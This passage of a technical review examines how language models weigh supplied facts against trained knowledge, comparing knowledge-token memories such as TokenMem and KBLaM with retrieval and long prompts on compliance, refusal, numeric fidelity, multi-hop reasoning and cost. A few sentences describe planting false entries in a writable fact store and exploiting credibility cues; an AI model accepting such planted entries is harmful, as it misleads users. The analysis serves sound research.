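Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In one passage about the First World War, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, asked them again with the altered one, and calculated the *memorization ratio*:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gave the substitute. On questions from the model's training set, the ratio rose from below 15% for small models to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion weights. Similarly, the earlier Facts as Experts model gave the substitute answer only 30% of the time.

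Part of this resistance came from how researchers altered the passages. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that names London as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, where everything except "London" still points to Washington. They instead had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer, and models usually gave that answer. When GPT-4 was given two such passages and none supporting its own answer, its memorization ratio (how often it kept its own answer rather than switching to the false one) was 8.9% on one set of questions. The ratio was 65.4% with one passage for each answer, and still 50.3% with two passages against its own answer and one in favor.

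Facts left over from before an edit could act like the supporting passage in this test. That may be why the successor to Facts as Experts overrode new facts less often once the related old ones were removed.

### What newer models do

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models available in May 2026 on 450 questions, mostly about films and books. Each question came with one confident false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The last two columns cover 100 of the questions.

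| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

Many of these false sentences did not contradict a fact the model had learned, since the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without them. In one version of the test, Llama adopted the false answer 83.0% of the time when its own answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the gap was about two points or less, so a lack of correct knowledge doesn't explain why they adopted false answers.

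Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about well-known subjects. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a better predictor than popularity is whether a fact changes over time or is in dispute, since models' answers about such facts are the hardest to change. That would be a problem for an editable store, because changing facts are the ones people most need to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but edits to a film's entry rarely mean that its director has changed.

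Models follow a passage less reliably when it is absurd. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models with passages that agreed with the model's own answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If the model's answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the planet's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its answer. When told to use its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with passages that agreed, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. The 33.7% overstates the harm from plausible contradictions, because they came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer.

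How closely a model follows a supplied fact therefore depends heavily on the instructions, how believable the fact is, and what else is in the prompt. Any comparison of two ways to supply facts has to hold all three constant.

### The argument for a separate channel

Yu and colleagues, who built TokenMem, blame the architecture for models' failure to follow supplied facts. In ordinary RAG, the passage and the question share one softmax. For a given query, let $S_K$ be the sum of the exponentials of the scores for the passage tokens and $S_X$ the same sum for the question tokens. If no value vector is longer than $C$, the length of what the passage contributes to the layer's output is limited by

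$$\|c_{\text{shared}}\|\le\frac{S_K}{S_K+S_X}\,C$$

Yu and colleagues argue that training makes a model strongly associate the question's tokens with one another, especially when the passage contradicts what the model learned. $S_X$ then becomes much larger than $S_K$, and the limit shrinks toward zero. If $S_K=1$, $S_X=99$ and $C=10$, the passage can contribute a vector of length at most 0.1.

TokenMem gives the passage its own softmax, as DecoupledRAG does, so the limit no longer depends on the question:

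$$\|c_{\text{separate}}\|\le C$$

In the example, the limit is 10 instead of 0.1. The result then passes through the trained matrix $W$, which Yu and colleagues call the *gate*. They conclude that the passage keeps a "non-vanishing presence" no matter how strong the model's prior belief is.

### Problems with the argument

The conclusion doesn't follow from the formulas, because both give only a maximum. Two value vectors of equal weight that point in opposite directions average to zero, even in a separate softmax. The gate can also undo the advantage. If $W$ shrinks its input by a factor of 100, the limit in the example returns to 0.1.

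$S_X$ measures how strongly the question's tokens match the query, not what the model learned in training. The token "Darwin" can receive a lot of attention whether or not the model's weights encode his birthplace. Much of a model's parametric knowledge seems to enter the residual stream through the feed-forward layers, which a separate softmax does not change.

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that certain feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of Llama 3 8B were more active when the model's answer contradicted a passage. They switched off eight of these layers and tested the model on six sets of questions for which its own answer conflicted with a correct passage. On average, the share of answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, and the share that matched the model's original answer fell from 10.9% to 6.3%. This is good evidence that the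 layers help produce answers from memory. Switching them off is less useful as a remedy, because once the team trained the model to prefer the passage, its answers matched the passage 69.5% of the time with the layers on or off.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) tested competition for attention more directly in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. They replaced the answer in each passage with something out of place, such as a dash, so that the models would answer from memory. One attention head still focused strongly on the replacement, so in that head, at least, the question had not drawn attention away from the passage.

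Basu and colleagues then tried two ways of making the model answer from the passage. Increasing the attention on the replaced word in a few layers worked for 92% of the questions, and replacing the outputs of the feed-forward layers most involved in recall with their averages worked for 68%. So extra attention helps, as Yu and colleagues would predict, but a model can also fail to follow a passage that already has plenty of attention. A dash is an odd answer, though, and more natural conflicts might work differently. Farahani and colleagues also found that pushing a model toward recall drew attention away from the supplied answer.

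Adjusting individual attention heads doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Memory vs. Context?* describes work in which heads that favored the supplied text and heads that favored memory switched roles after a slight change in the conflict.

### The experiment on five models

Yu and colleagues trained TokenMem's gates in two phases and kept the language models frozen. The first phase used 50,000 questions about recent news, each with a correct passage that contained the answer. The second phase mixed these with questions whose passages supported a wrong answer, and trained the gates to make the model give that answer.

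For the false passages, they took multiple-choice questions in school science and medicine and had another language model write 150 to 200 words supporting a wrong option. In one passage, gasoline engines turn the energy in fuel into nuclear energy through "cold fusion ignition". They call the share of answers that match the false passage *knowledge compliance*. The table compares knowledge compliance with accuracy on news questions that came with correct passages, both in percent.

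| Model | False science: RAG | False science: TokenMem | False medicine: RAG | False medicine: TokenMem | Correct news: RAG | Correct news: TokenMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0 | 69.0 | 52.3 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.4 | 40.2 | 47.4 | 61.5 | 96.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 84.6 | 96.6 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 41.2 | 45.4 | 27.6 | 91.7 | 69.2 |
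| OLMo 3 7B | 32.9 | 47.5 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 95.1 | 80.0 |

TokenMem's average lead over RAG was 33 points on science and 10 on medicine, with large differences between models. The 69–70% in the paper's abstract applies only to Qwen3-4B. Llama followed false medical passages less often with TokenMem than with RAG, but it also failed to benefit from correct ones. It answered 54.7% of ordinary medical questions correctly with correct passages through TokenMem, and 68.8% with no passage. With correct passages, RAG was more accurate than TokenMem for all five models on news, medicine and a broad test of general knowledge.

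Without the second phase of training, Qwen3-8B followed false science passages only 2.4% of the time and false medical ones 20.0%, far below untrained RAG. This is the most informative result for the architectural argument because the separate softmax was already in place. It was also delivering content, since the same partly trained system answered 81.2% of the news questions correctly, up from 49.1% without passages. Yu and colleagues conclude that the channel provides the capacity to follow a contradicting passage and that training on conflicts activates it. That is a fair reading, but the same training might have worked just as well without the channel.

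Their other evidence for the argument is thin. They write that larger models comply less under RAG, which stronger beliefs would explain. But the three Qwen models scored 20.0%, 19.4% and 19.1% on science, differences small enough to be chance. They also report that TokenMem's lead for Qwen3-8B on science was largest on questions that all three Qwen models could answer unaided, where it was 19.1 points. But the table gives an overall lead of 20.8 points. An overall lead can't exceed the largest lead in any group, so the two figures can't describe the same questions. They also found that the gates let more through during conflicts, but they measured this on the 100 pairs of passages where the difference was greatest.

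### What would be a fair comparison?

The RAG system in this experiment had two disadvantages. Yu and colleagues trained TokenMem on conflicts of the same kind but did not train the RAG system. They also compressed each RAG passage to 64 tokens, perhaps a quarter to a third of its length, while TokenMem could read up to 256. The compressed passages must usually have kept the answer, since RAG did so well on news. But a false claim needs more support than a true one, and compression would have removed most of the made-up studies and explanations that supported the claim about nuclear engines.

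TokenMem may have been trained on some of the test questions. Yu and colleagues say they kept the test data separate, but the number of questions they list for each test equals the total number of false passages they created, 2,745 for science and 1,146 for medicine. They don't give the sizes of the separate training and test sets.

Ordinary training can make a model much more compliant without a separate channel. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, and the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. In the ParamMute experiments, Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with false passages in the prompt, using questions from a source outside their training data:

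| Method | Answers that matched the false passage |
|---|---|
| Untrained RAG | 26.2% |
| RAG with a reworded prompt | 66.2% |
| RAG after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% |
| RAG after fine-tuning that included false passages | 82.0% |

These percentages aren't comparable with TokenMem's, because the questions and passages were different. They do show that untrained RAG is a weak baseline, since a better prompt alone added 40 points, more than TokenMem's average lead on science.

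Yu and colleagues give several reasons for not training the RAG system. They say that studies of knowledge conflict usually compare against untrained RAG, that fine-tuning would change the model's weights, so users couldn't restore the original model by removing the addition, and that a fine-tuned model's compliance might be superficial. The second reason doesn't rule out LoRA, the kind of fine-tuning they discuss, because it trains small matrices that can stay separate from the original weights. TokenMem's own gates have the same form. TokenMem's compliance could just as easily be superficial, since it learned to give the passage's answer from the same sort of examples.

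A fair control would use the same frozen model with the full passage in the prompt, and add a LoRA adapter with as many trained weights as TokenMem's gates. The adapter would train on the same examples in the same two phases. The main remaining difference would be whether the passage had its own softmax. The test should give both systems false passages on a subject that neither had trained on, with and without an instruction to follow the passage. If TokenMem still did much better, the architectural argument would have real support.

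### When should a model follow the store?

A clinic that stores a new drug warning wants the model to use it even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The same behavior is harmful if the entry is wrong. A model would score a success on Yu and colleagues' test by following the passage about nuclear engines, and a failure by dismissing it.

TokenMem replies that its entries are "user-authorized", like a write to a database, so a model that follows them is under the user's control, not gullible. This is reasonable for a small store that one careful person maintains. Larger stores usually contain material that nobody has checked. Software may have extracted the facts from documents, often imperfectly, as with Miller and colleagues' film data. Authorizing an entry also doesn't authorize its use in every answer. TokenMem retrieves the single passage most similar to the question,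 which may be a correct passage about something else. And if an attacker gains permission to write to the store, every planted entry counts as authorized. Xie and colleagues warned in 2023 that disinformation from outside tools could easily deceive language models.

A model that answers with the stored fact can still retain the answer it learned in training. In one sample, Qwen3-8B with TokenMem first explains that all the colors of visible light combine to make white, then notes that the passage gives the answer as gray, and answers gray. A user who saw only the final answer wouldn't be warned of the conflict. Reporting the conflict would often be better than giving one answer without mentioning it, but models don't do so reliably. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two passages that plausibly contradicted each other and expected it to identify both answers, it scored 59.7 out of 100.

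Models can also discount a source when told to. Telling Claude and GPT-5.5 to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors cut the rate at which they accepted false sentences to under 8%. Jeripity Venkata suggests that similar instructions could partly protect against planted text, but has not tested them against deliberate attacks. The same instruction would presumably block genuine updates just as effectively, so it helps only if the system can already identify unreliable entries.

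Without such an instruction, whether a model accepts an entry depends partly on its content. GPT-5.2 kept its own answer far more often when the contradiction was implausible. This gives some protection against absurd entries but little against a false but believable dosage. TokenMem's training works against that protection, because it rewards the model for accepting claims like the one about nuclear engines. Its gates also have no separate input for an entry's origin, so a model could distinguish a regulator's notice from a forum post only by the passage's text.

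Research on whether models weigh the reliability of a source is recent. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) says it knows of no earlier work on knowledge conflicts that considered credibility. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures it with a group conversation in which several sources estimate the same quantity. One source's message varies in how credible it looks, and the model has to settle on an estimate $\hat y$. Its reliance on that source is

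$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}$$

where $a$ is the source's own estimate and $c$ is the average of the others. If the others average 100, the source says 200 and the model answers 150, the index is 0.5. A sensible model's index should rise when the source has better evidence and stay put when the message merely looks more professional. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which presents another test of this kind, cautions that responding to signs of reliability is not the same as being right, and that people who know which signs a model responds to could use them to mislead it.

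## Can the model reason with stored facts, and decline to answer when none fits?

No store covers every question, and attention by itself doesn't show that a fact is missing, because the softmax weights add up to one whether or not anything matches. Even when the right fact is there, its vector may have lost a date or a name, or the question may need several facts at once, and better search doesn't solve any of these problems.

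### When nothing in the store fits

A *null entry* is a stored item that stands for "no match". Facts as Experts had one, and the more weight it received, the more the model relied on its own knowledge. A *trained refusal* is a sentence that the model learns to write when the answer is missing, as in KBLaM. An *acceptance threshold* is the score below which the system ignores a match.

After a null match or a rejected entry, the model still answers from its weights unless it has been trained to refuse. That fallback is reasonable for trivia, but the model should refuse if the question is about a clause in a client's contract, because any answer written without the store would be a guess.

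All of these become less reliable as the store grows. A null entry shares the softmax with the facts, so distractors dilute its weight too. With a threshold, a larger store makes it more likely that some irrelevant fact scores high enough to be accepted. Suppose the scores of irrelevant facts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system accepts any fact that scores at least 3. When the answer is missing from a store of 100 facts, the system correctly finds no match about 87% of the time. With 10,000 facts, at least one almost always scores above 3. Raising the threshold to 4.2 restores the 87%, but the system then rejects every correct fact that scores between 3 and 4.2.

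Wang and colleagues tested KBLaM's refusals with 100 questions, 80 with an answer in the store and 20 without. They compared KBLaM with plain Llama 3, whose prompt contained the facts and an instruction to say so if it could not find the information. They measured *precision*, the share of refusals that were justified, and *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. A model that refuses all 20 unanswerable questions and 20 answerable ones has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

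As the store grew, recall stayed about the same for both models, but precision fell because they refused more questions they could have answered. Precision fell faster for the model with the facts in its prompt. That comparison covers only stores of up to 200 triples, the limit of the prompt version. It also favors KBLaM, which was trained to refuse, while the other model was only instructed to.

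Precision also depends on the mix of questions. A model that refuses every unanswerable question and a quarter of the answerable ones has a precision of 50% in this test, but its precision would be only about 4% if one question in 100 were unanswerable. The share of answerable questions that the model refuses is more useful to anyone running such a system.

The test doesn't count a wrong answer to an answerable question as an error, so a model would score just as well if it answered from the wrong triple. The steady recall therefore can't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that neither model starts to make things up as the store grows.

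Yu and colleagues saw the opposite error in their tests of SR-KI. As the store grew beyond 1,000 entries, both SR-KI and their version of KBLaM had trouble refusing unanswerable questions. The KBLaM result means little, since that version hardly produced meaningful answers of any kind at 10,000 entries. SR-KI's trouble may come from its search, which always passes on the 100 best entries. In a store of 40,000, some of these will resemble the question even if none answers it. KBLaM, as Wang and colleagues ran it, keeps every entry, so in a large store the right fact may get so little weight that the model refuses an answerable question.

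The extra training that taught SR-KI to search also made it somewhat worse at declining to answer when no entry fits. That training rewards the model for scoring right entries above wrong ones, so a question with no right entry provides no such comparison. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a loss at the retrieval stage to address this.

### Accepting one fact or none

*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for a fact from the decision to use it. The system gives a frozen language model an editable store of questions and answers. It also has two trained memories that adjust the model's general predictions, and a *router* that sets how much weight each gets. The system handles a new question as follows.

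1. The system turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a query vector. It scores every stored question by a mixture of vector similarity and shared words, and takes the best match.

2. A small classifier, the *gate*, estimates the probability that the stored answer is right. It uses the match's score, its lead over the second-best match, the words it shares with the question, how far the answers of other close matches agree, and the probability that the model already gives to the first token of the stored answer.

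3. If the estimate reaches a threshold, which was 0.35 in most of the tests, the system accepts the answer. The probability of each next token then becomes
$$p = 0.2\,p_{\text{model}} + 0.8\,p_{\text{stored}}$$
where $p_{\text{stored}}$ is 1 for the next token of the stored answer and 0 for all others. That token always gets at least 0.8, so the system copies the answer exactly.

4. If the estimate is too low, the model answers as if the store were empty.

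This is top-k retrieval with k = 1 followed by copying, and no attention layer reads the stored answer.

To test updates, Lu and colleagues picked 200 questions that the model got wrong and 200 that it got right, separately for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They stored the correct answers to the questions each model got wrong. Llama then answered all 200 of those correctly, and Mistral answered 199. The store changed one of the 400 answers that were already correct, replacing 2017, the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, with "May 11, 2018".

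Both halves of this test were easy. The first used the stored questions word for word, so Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it only measures how reliably the system reads back what someone has written. In the second, the model already had the right answer and so gave little probability to most wrong ones, which helped the gate reject them. The test leaves out the hard case, a question that neither the model nor the store can answer.

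A store of 200 entries is also small. Lu and colleagues warn that in a larger store more entries compete for each question, which makes the system more likely to retrieve a wrong fact and accept it. They consider the design better suited to targeted updates than to very large stores.

Keeping the decision separate mattered. When Lu and colleagues let the router set the store's weight, along with those of the model and the trained memories, the same entries added about 1 point on three sets of questions, compared with about 8 when the gate decided. The router had trained while the store was empty or nearly empty, so it had learned to give the store little weight. A null entry could fail in the same way if too many of its training questions had no answer in the store.

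### Names, dates and numbers

Copying a stored answer preserves every digit, but encoding it as a fixed-length vector often doesn't. Sentence encoders learn to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so reports that market share grew by 2% and by 20% can get similar vectors. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), who use this example in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used encoders on synthetic financial text and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly.

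A weighted average can easily obscure a small difference between vectors. Suppose the value vector is (10, 1.0) for 2% and (10, 1.2) for 20%. If attention puts 95% of its weight on the 2% fact and 5% on an unrelated fact with the value (0, 5), it returns (9.5, 1.2). The first number is still close to 10, so the topic is clear, but the second now matches the value for 20%.

The vectors have enough room for the details. KBLaM's encoder produces 1,536 numbers per text, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so one vector could in principle record more than 1,400 tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reached similar figures by training a single input vector for each text until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens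 with at least 99% accuracy. For random words, which the model can't guess from context, the limit was 792. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports the same kind of word-for-word recovery. But each of these vectors needs its own training run. According to Kuratov and colleagues, encoders that simply process a new text rarely shorten it more than about tenfold without loss.

Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, measured what gets lost in a system resembling KBLaM. The system, xRAG, uses a frozen encoder and a small trained network to turn a text into one vector, which a frozen Mistral 7B reads as if it were a token in the prompt. They asked Mistral to write out the original text and counted how many of its names, dates, numbers and other specifics came back. When they encoded each sentence as a separate vector,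 only 13% did. They then retrained the small network, first on single sentences and then on longer texts split into sentences, and the share rose to 50%. Numbers alone showed a similar pattern:

| Numbers recovered | One vector per text | One vector per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 23% | 9% |
| Retrained on sentences | 36% | 50% |

More vectors helped only after the network had trained on texts split in this way, and half of the numbers were still lost.

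A triple's value is often much shorter than these texts, but accuracy drops even for short values, such as names. With 100 entries in the store, SR-KI nearly always found the right ones, yet its answers had a BERTScore of only 0.85, compared with 0.99 for a model with the facts in its prompt. The loss probably occurred in the vectors or in how the model read them.

Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting how strongly KBLaM compresses each fact, which would mean using more vectors for some facts. Each extra value would need its own key, or attention would average the values into one vector again. With four knowledge tokens per fact, 10,000 facts would take 21 GB in Llama 3 8B, compared with 5.2 GB with one.

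*Knowledge Packs* (2026) stores the model's ordinary KV cache for the facts, with a key and a value for every token, instead of using a separate encoder. In Llama 3 8B, a 20-token fact would take about 2.6 MB, five times as much as one knowledge token. The method also encodes all the facts as one text, which makes them harder to edit than knowledge tokens. Keeping names and numbers as text and using vectors for the rest would take much less memory, and Łajewska and colleagues propose this combination for future work.

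### Questions that need several facts

*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can reason with supplied facts that they lacked or had learned wrongly. Its benchmark, TRACK, has 500 problems in each of three areas: chains of two to six Wikidata facts, Python programs that use library functions, and multi-step mathematics. One Wikidata question asks where the spouse of the UK prime minister was born. A model that learned that Rishi Sunak was prime minister has to start from Keir Starmer instead to answer correctly as of September 2025.

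Feng and colleagues split each problem into the facts it requires, four or five on average. They asked the model for each fact ten times and counted the fact as missing if the right answer wasn't the most common one. Then they gave the model the whole problem, with the missing facts added to the prompt as text.

They scored whether the final answer was correct and, separately, whether the written reasoning agreed with every required fact. A *holistic pass* requires both. This excludes answers that are correct by luck, for example because the old and new officeholders' spouses were born in the same place. When given the missing facts, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly but achieved a holistic pass on only 13.1%.

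In a second experiment, each prompt also contained the facts the model had been missing for other questions. The table gives the percentage of holistic passes on the Wikidata questions.

| Model | No facts | Facts for this question | Facts for 10 questions | Facts for 100 questions | Facts for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
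| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini | – | 79.6 | 80.3 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The smallest Qwen model lost most of its ability to use the facts when its prompt contained the facts for all 500 questions. Those facts came to at most about 2,000 short sentences, far fewer than the 10,000 triples that KBLaM can hold. The larger Qwen models' scores fell less, but the 8B model did worse than the 4B one, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. The scores of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, hardly changed, which suggests that the steep drop is a weakness of particular small models. Feng and colleagues tested nothing newer than spring 2025, so their results can't show how today's best models would do.

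The scoring may also account for part of the fall. When Feng and colleagues let Qwen-3 1.7B reason at greater length on the mathematics problems, its correct answers rose from 57.6% to 75.6% while its holistic passes fell from 49.2% to 7.1%. The graded text probably left out many of the steps, since the model is unlikely to have reasoned so much worse while answering better. Some of the 61-point drop on the Wikidata questions could likewise reflect missing steps rather than wrong answers.

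In programming, models often used the facts correctly but still wrote programs that didn't work. With the missing facts supplied, o4-mini used all the required library functions correctly in 77.0% of its programs, but only 40.6% did so and also worked (a "holistic pass"). Supplying the facts helped far less here than on the Wikidata questions, raising GPT-4.1-mini's score only from 35.9% to 36.8%. Feng and colleagues stress that supplied facts can make models worse, but when they added a problem's own facts to the prompt, without longer reasoning, every decline in holistic passes was small enough to be due to chance.

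### Would the same happen with vectors?

Some of these failures should also occur with a memory of vectors, because irrelevant facts take softmax weight away from the right ones in both cases. The programming failures, too, occurred after the model had used the facts correctly.

Putting facts in the prompt as text still has an advantage over KBLaM, because the model can use one fact when processing another. For example, when it reads a sentence about Keir Starmer's spouse, it can draw on an earlier sentence saying that Starmer is prime minister, and so connect the two before it begins its answer. KBLaM would need two lookups in a row.

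The xRAG experiments suggest that facts can be much harder to combine when they are stored as vectors rather than text. On HotpotQA, Łajewska and colleagues compared the original text with their retrained sentence vectors. With only the relevant paragraphs, Mistral answered 78.7% of questions correctly from text and 46.2% from vectors. With all ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, it scored 71.3% from text and 14.5% from vectors. It scored about 28% with no paragraphs, so adding the full set of vectors lowered its accuracy. Unlike knowledge tokens, these vectors could attend to one another, since they entered the model as ordinary prompt tokens. But knowledge tokens have separate keys, which may make it easier for the model to ignore irrelevant facts.

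Neither KBLaM nor SR-KI has had a comparable test. Both teams leave multi-hop questions to future work, and SR-KI's questions about two entities require two separate answers. The Wikidata chains in TRACK would suit such a test because each link is already a triple. Researchers could give the same language model the same facts once as text and once as knowledge tokens, with the same distractors each time.

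Deleting one link from each chain would also make a harder refusal test than KBLaM's, where the unanswerable questions were about things entirely absent from the store. Suppose the store still records that Mara works for Northwind but no longer records where Northwind's office is. A question about the city where Mara's employer has its office would match the remaining entry very well, so it would pass a threshold on the best match even though the store lacks the answer.

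## When is this better than putting the facts in the prompt?

There are simpler ways to give a model facts than to store them as vectors for its attention layers. The prompt can contain all of the facts as text, or only a few that a search system picks for each question. The model can also query an ordinary database while it writes. The choice depends on how many facts there are, how often they change and how exact the answers must be.

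### The cost of supplying 10,000 facts

To compare the resources each method needs, suppose there are 10,000 triples, each taking 20 tokens as text, and that a question also takes 20 tokens. The language model has the dimensions of Llama 3 8B but, unlike Llama, accepts a prompt of 200,000 tokens. The search system retrieves five triples, using vectors of 1,536 numbers. A database query takes 50 tokens, including its result and a short description of the entity in the question. Every stored number takes two bytes.

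| | All facts in the prompt | Five retrieved facts | Knowledge tokens | Database query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed, first question | 200,020 | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| Tokens processed, later questions | 20 with a KV cache, 200,020 without | 120 | 20 | 70 |
| Multiplications, later questions (trillions) | 1.2 with a cache, 6,800 without | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Stored memory | 26 GB of cache | 31 MB of vectors, 1 MB of text | 5.2 GB | 1 MB of text, up to 8 MB of entity vectors |
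| Work to change one fact | Recompute the cache from that fact on, 100,000 tokens on average | Compute one search vector | Compute one value vector per layer | Change one record |

Processing each token takes about 8 billion multiplications, one per model weight. In each of the model's 1,024 heads, comparing a query with a key takes another 128 multiplications, and weighting the value takes 128 more. These figures leave out the answer and the smaller networks that encode questions or identify entities.

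Putting five retrieved facts in the prompt takes about four times as many multiplications as using 10,000 knowledge tokens. The five facts add 100 tokens that pass through every weight in the model, while knowledge tokens take part only in attention.

For every token of the answer, the GPU has to read the weights and all the stored keys and values from its memory. That comes to 16 GB with five retrieved facts, 21 GB with knowledge tokens and 42 GB with all the facts in the prompt. Retrieval should therefore be somewhat faster than knowledge tokens for a single user and a long answer.

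Wang and colleagues measured the opposite. KBLaM generated tokens faster than RAG with five triples at every store size they timed, even though they left out RAG's search time. They attribute this to the length of the retrieved text, but five short triples should hardly slow a model down. They also found that RAG used as much memory as KBLaM did with 512 triples. By the sizes above, the keys and values should take about 13 MB for RAG and 268 MB for KBLaM. Both results suggest that something other than the stored facts accounted for most of the time and memory their RAG system used.

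### Quadratic cost and caching

Wang and colleagues contrast KBLaM, whose computation and memory use grow linearly, with a long prompt, for which they grow quadratically. This holds for computation on the first question but, as they note, not for later questions that reuse a KV cache. Memory use grows quadratically only if the software stores the whole table of attention weights, which would take 80 GB per head for 200,000 tokens. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes the same result in blocks without storing the full table, so its memory use grows linearly with prompt length.

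The limits on prompt size in published tests therefore probably come from the software. Huang and colleagues report that putting more than 100 triples in the prompt takes over 48 GB of memory. Even at 50 tokens per triple, the cache for 100 triples would take only 0.7 GB, and a 48 GB GPU holding 16 GB of model weights has room for a cache of more than 200,000 tokens. Their software may have stored the attention weights of every layer, which would take about 51 GB. The limit of 200 triples in the KBLaM tests, on an 80 GB GPU, probably has a similar cause.

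Giving a model passages as a precomputed KV cache can produce the same answers as putting them in the prompt. *Knowledge Packs* compared the two methods on two models with 8 billion weights, using the same passages. On 700 HotpotQA questions, both methods always gave the same answer. Qwen3-8B answered 65.2% correctly with either method, compared with 28.4% without passages. But when the cache left out the formatting that normally surrounds a chat model's instructions, accuracy fell by about six points. A comparison that overlooks this could wrongly suggest that one method is more accurate than the other.

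*Knowledge Packs* calls this delivery at "zero token cost", but the cached tokens still take up memory and attention for every question and count toward the model's context limit. For its largest store, of 5,000 facts, the system finds the best match by ordinary vector search and computes that fact's cache at query time, which is RAG with a single retrieved fact.

### Accuracy against text in the prompt

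In the AtlasKV tests, GPT-4o scored answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.9 with the facts in its prompt, as long as they fit in memory. With 10,000 triples, AtlasKV scored 0.46 on web pages and 0.51 on scientific papers.

These figures suggest that a search system would match AtlasKV if it found the right triple for slightly less than half of the questions. This assumes that the model scores 0.9 when the right triple is in its prompt. It also assumes that, without the triple, the model scores 0.11 on web pages and 0.14 on scientific papers, as AtlasKV did with small stores that lacked the answers. The estimate is rough because the prompt scores come from much smaller stores.

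One example shows the difference in quality. The stored fact was Morocco's opinion that synthetic biology "should be considered as a new and emerging issue". With 100 triples in the prompt, the model's output repeated this exactly. AtlasKV's output was that synthetic biology should be considered "as a new frontier", and KBLaM's output was a request for more context.

SR-KI also answered less accurately than a model with the facts in its prompt. So did TokenMem when Yu and colleagues supplied correct passages.

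Few of these papers include a strong search system for comparison:

| System | Text baseline | Search baseline |
|---|---|---|
| KBLaM | All facts in the prompt, up to 200 triples | BM25 keyword search, only for finding facts |
| AtlasKV | All facts in the prompt, up to about 100 triples | None |
| SR-KI | All facts in the prompt | A sentence encoder with no training on the task, only for finding facts |
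| TokenMem | The supplied passage, compressed | None |
| KARLA | All facts about the entity in question | Entity linking |
| BlockSearch | None | Vector search with the same base model and training data |

Huang and colleagues say their experiments show AtlasKV's advantage over RAG, but they never tested it against a system with a retriever. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues measured how well the same language model answers when its prompt contains five triples from a trained retriever, which is what most people would build instead. The Memory Sparse Attention paper compared its system's answers with those of full RAG systems, and the system's advantage depended on which tests were counted.

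### Searching a million tokens in the prompt

BlockSearch is the best test of whether attention can replace a search system. Gollapudi and colleagues built the model from Qwen3-0.6B to study diluted attention. They gave each document a random four-digit code, and the model reads a question and writes the code of the document that answers it. As in Memory Sparse Attention, the model processes each document separately.

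Because the codes are random, the model can't learn to associate them with places in the list. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained the model on codes it had begun to write itself, including wrong ones, because ordinary training would have shown it only correct digits. Without these two changes, the model found almost nothing among 5,000 documents.

The test collections were difficult because, for each of 400 questions, the team included the right document and up to 24 others that closely resembled an answer. This produced about 10,000 documents and a million tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the first document named was a right one, using the largest collection from each source.

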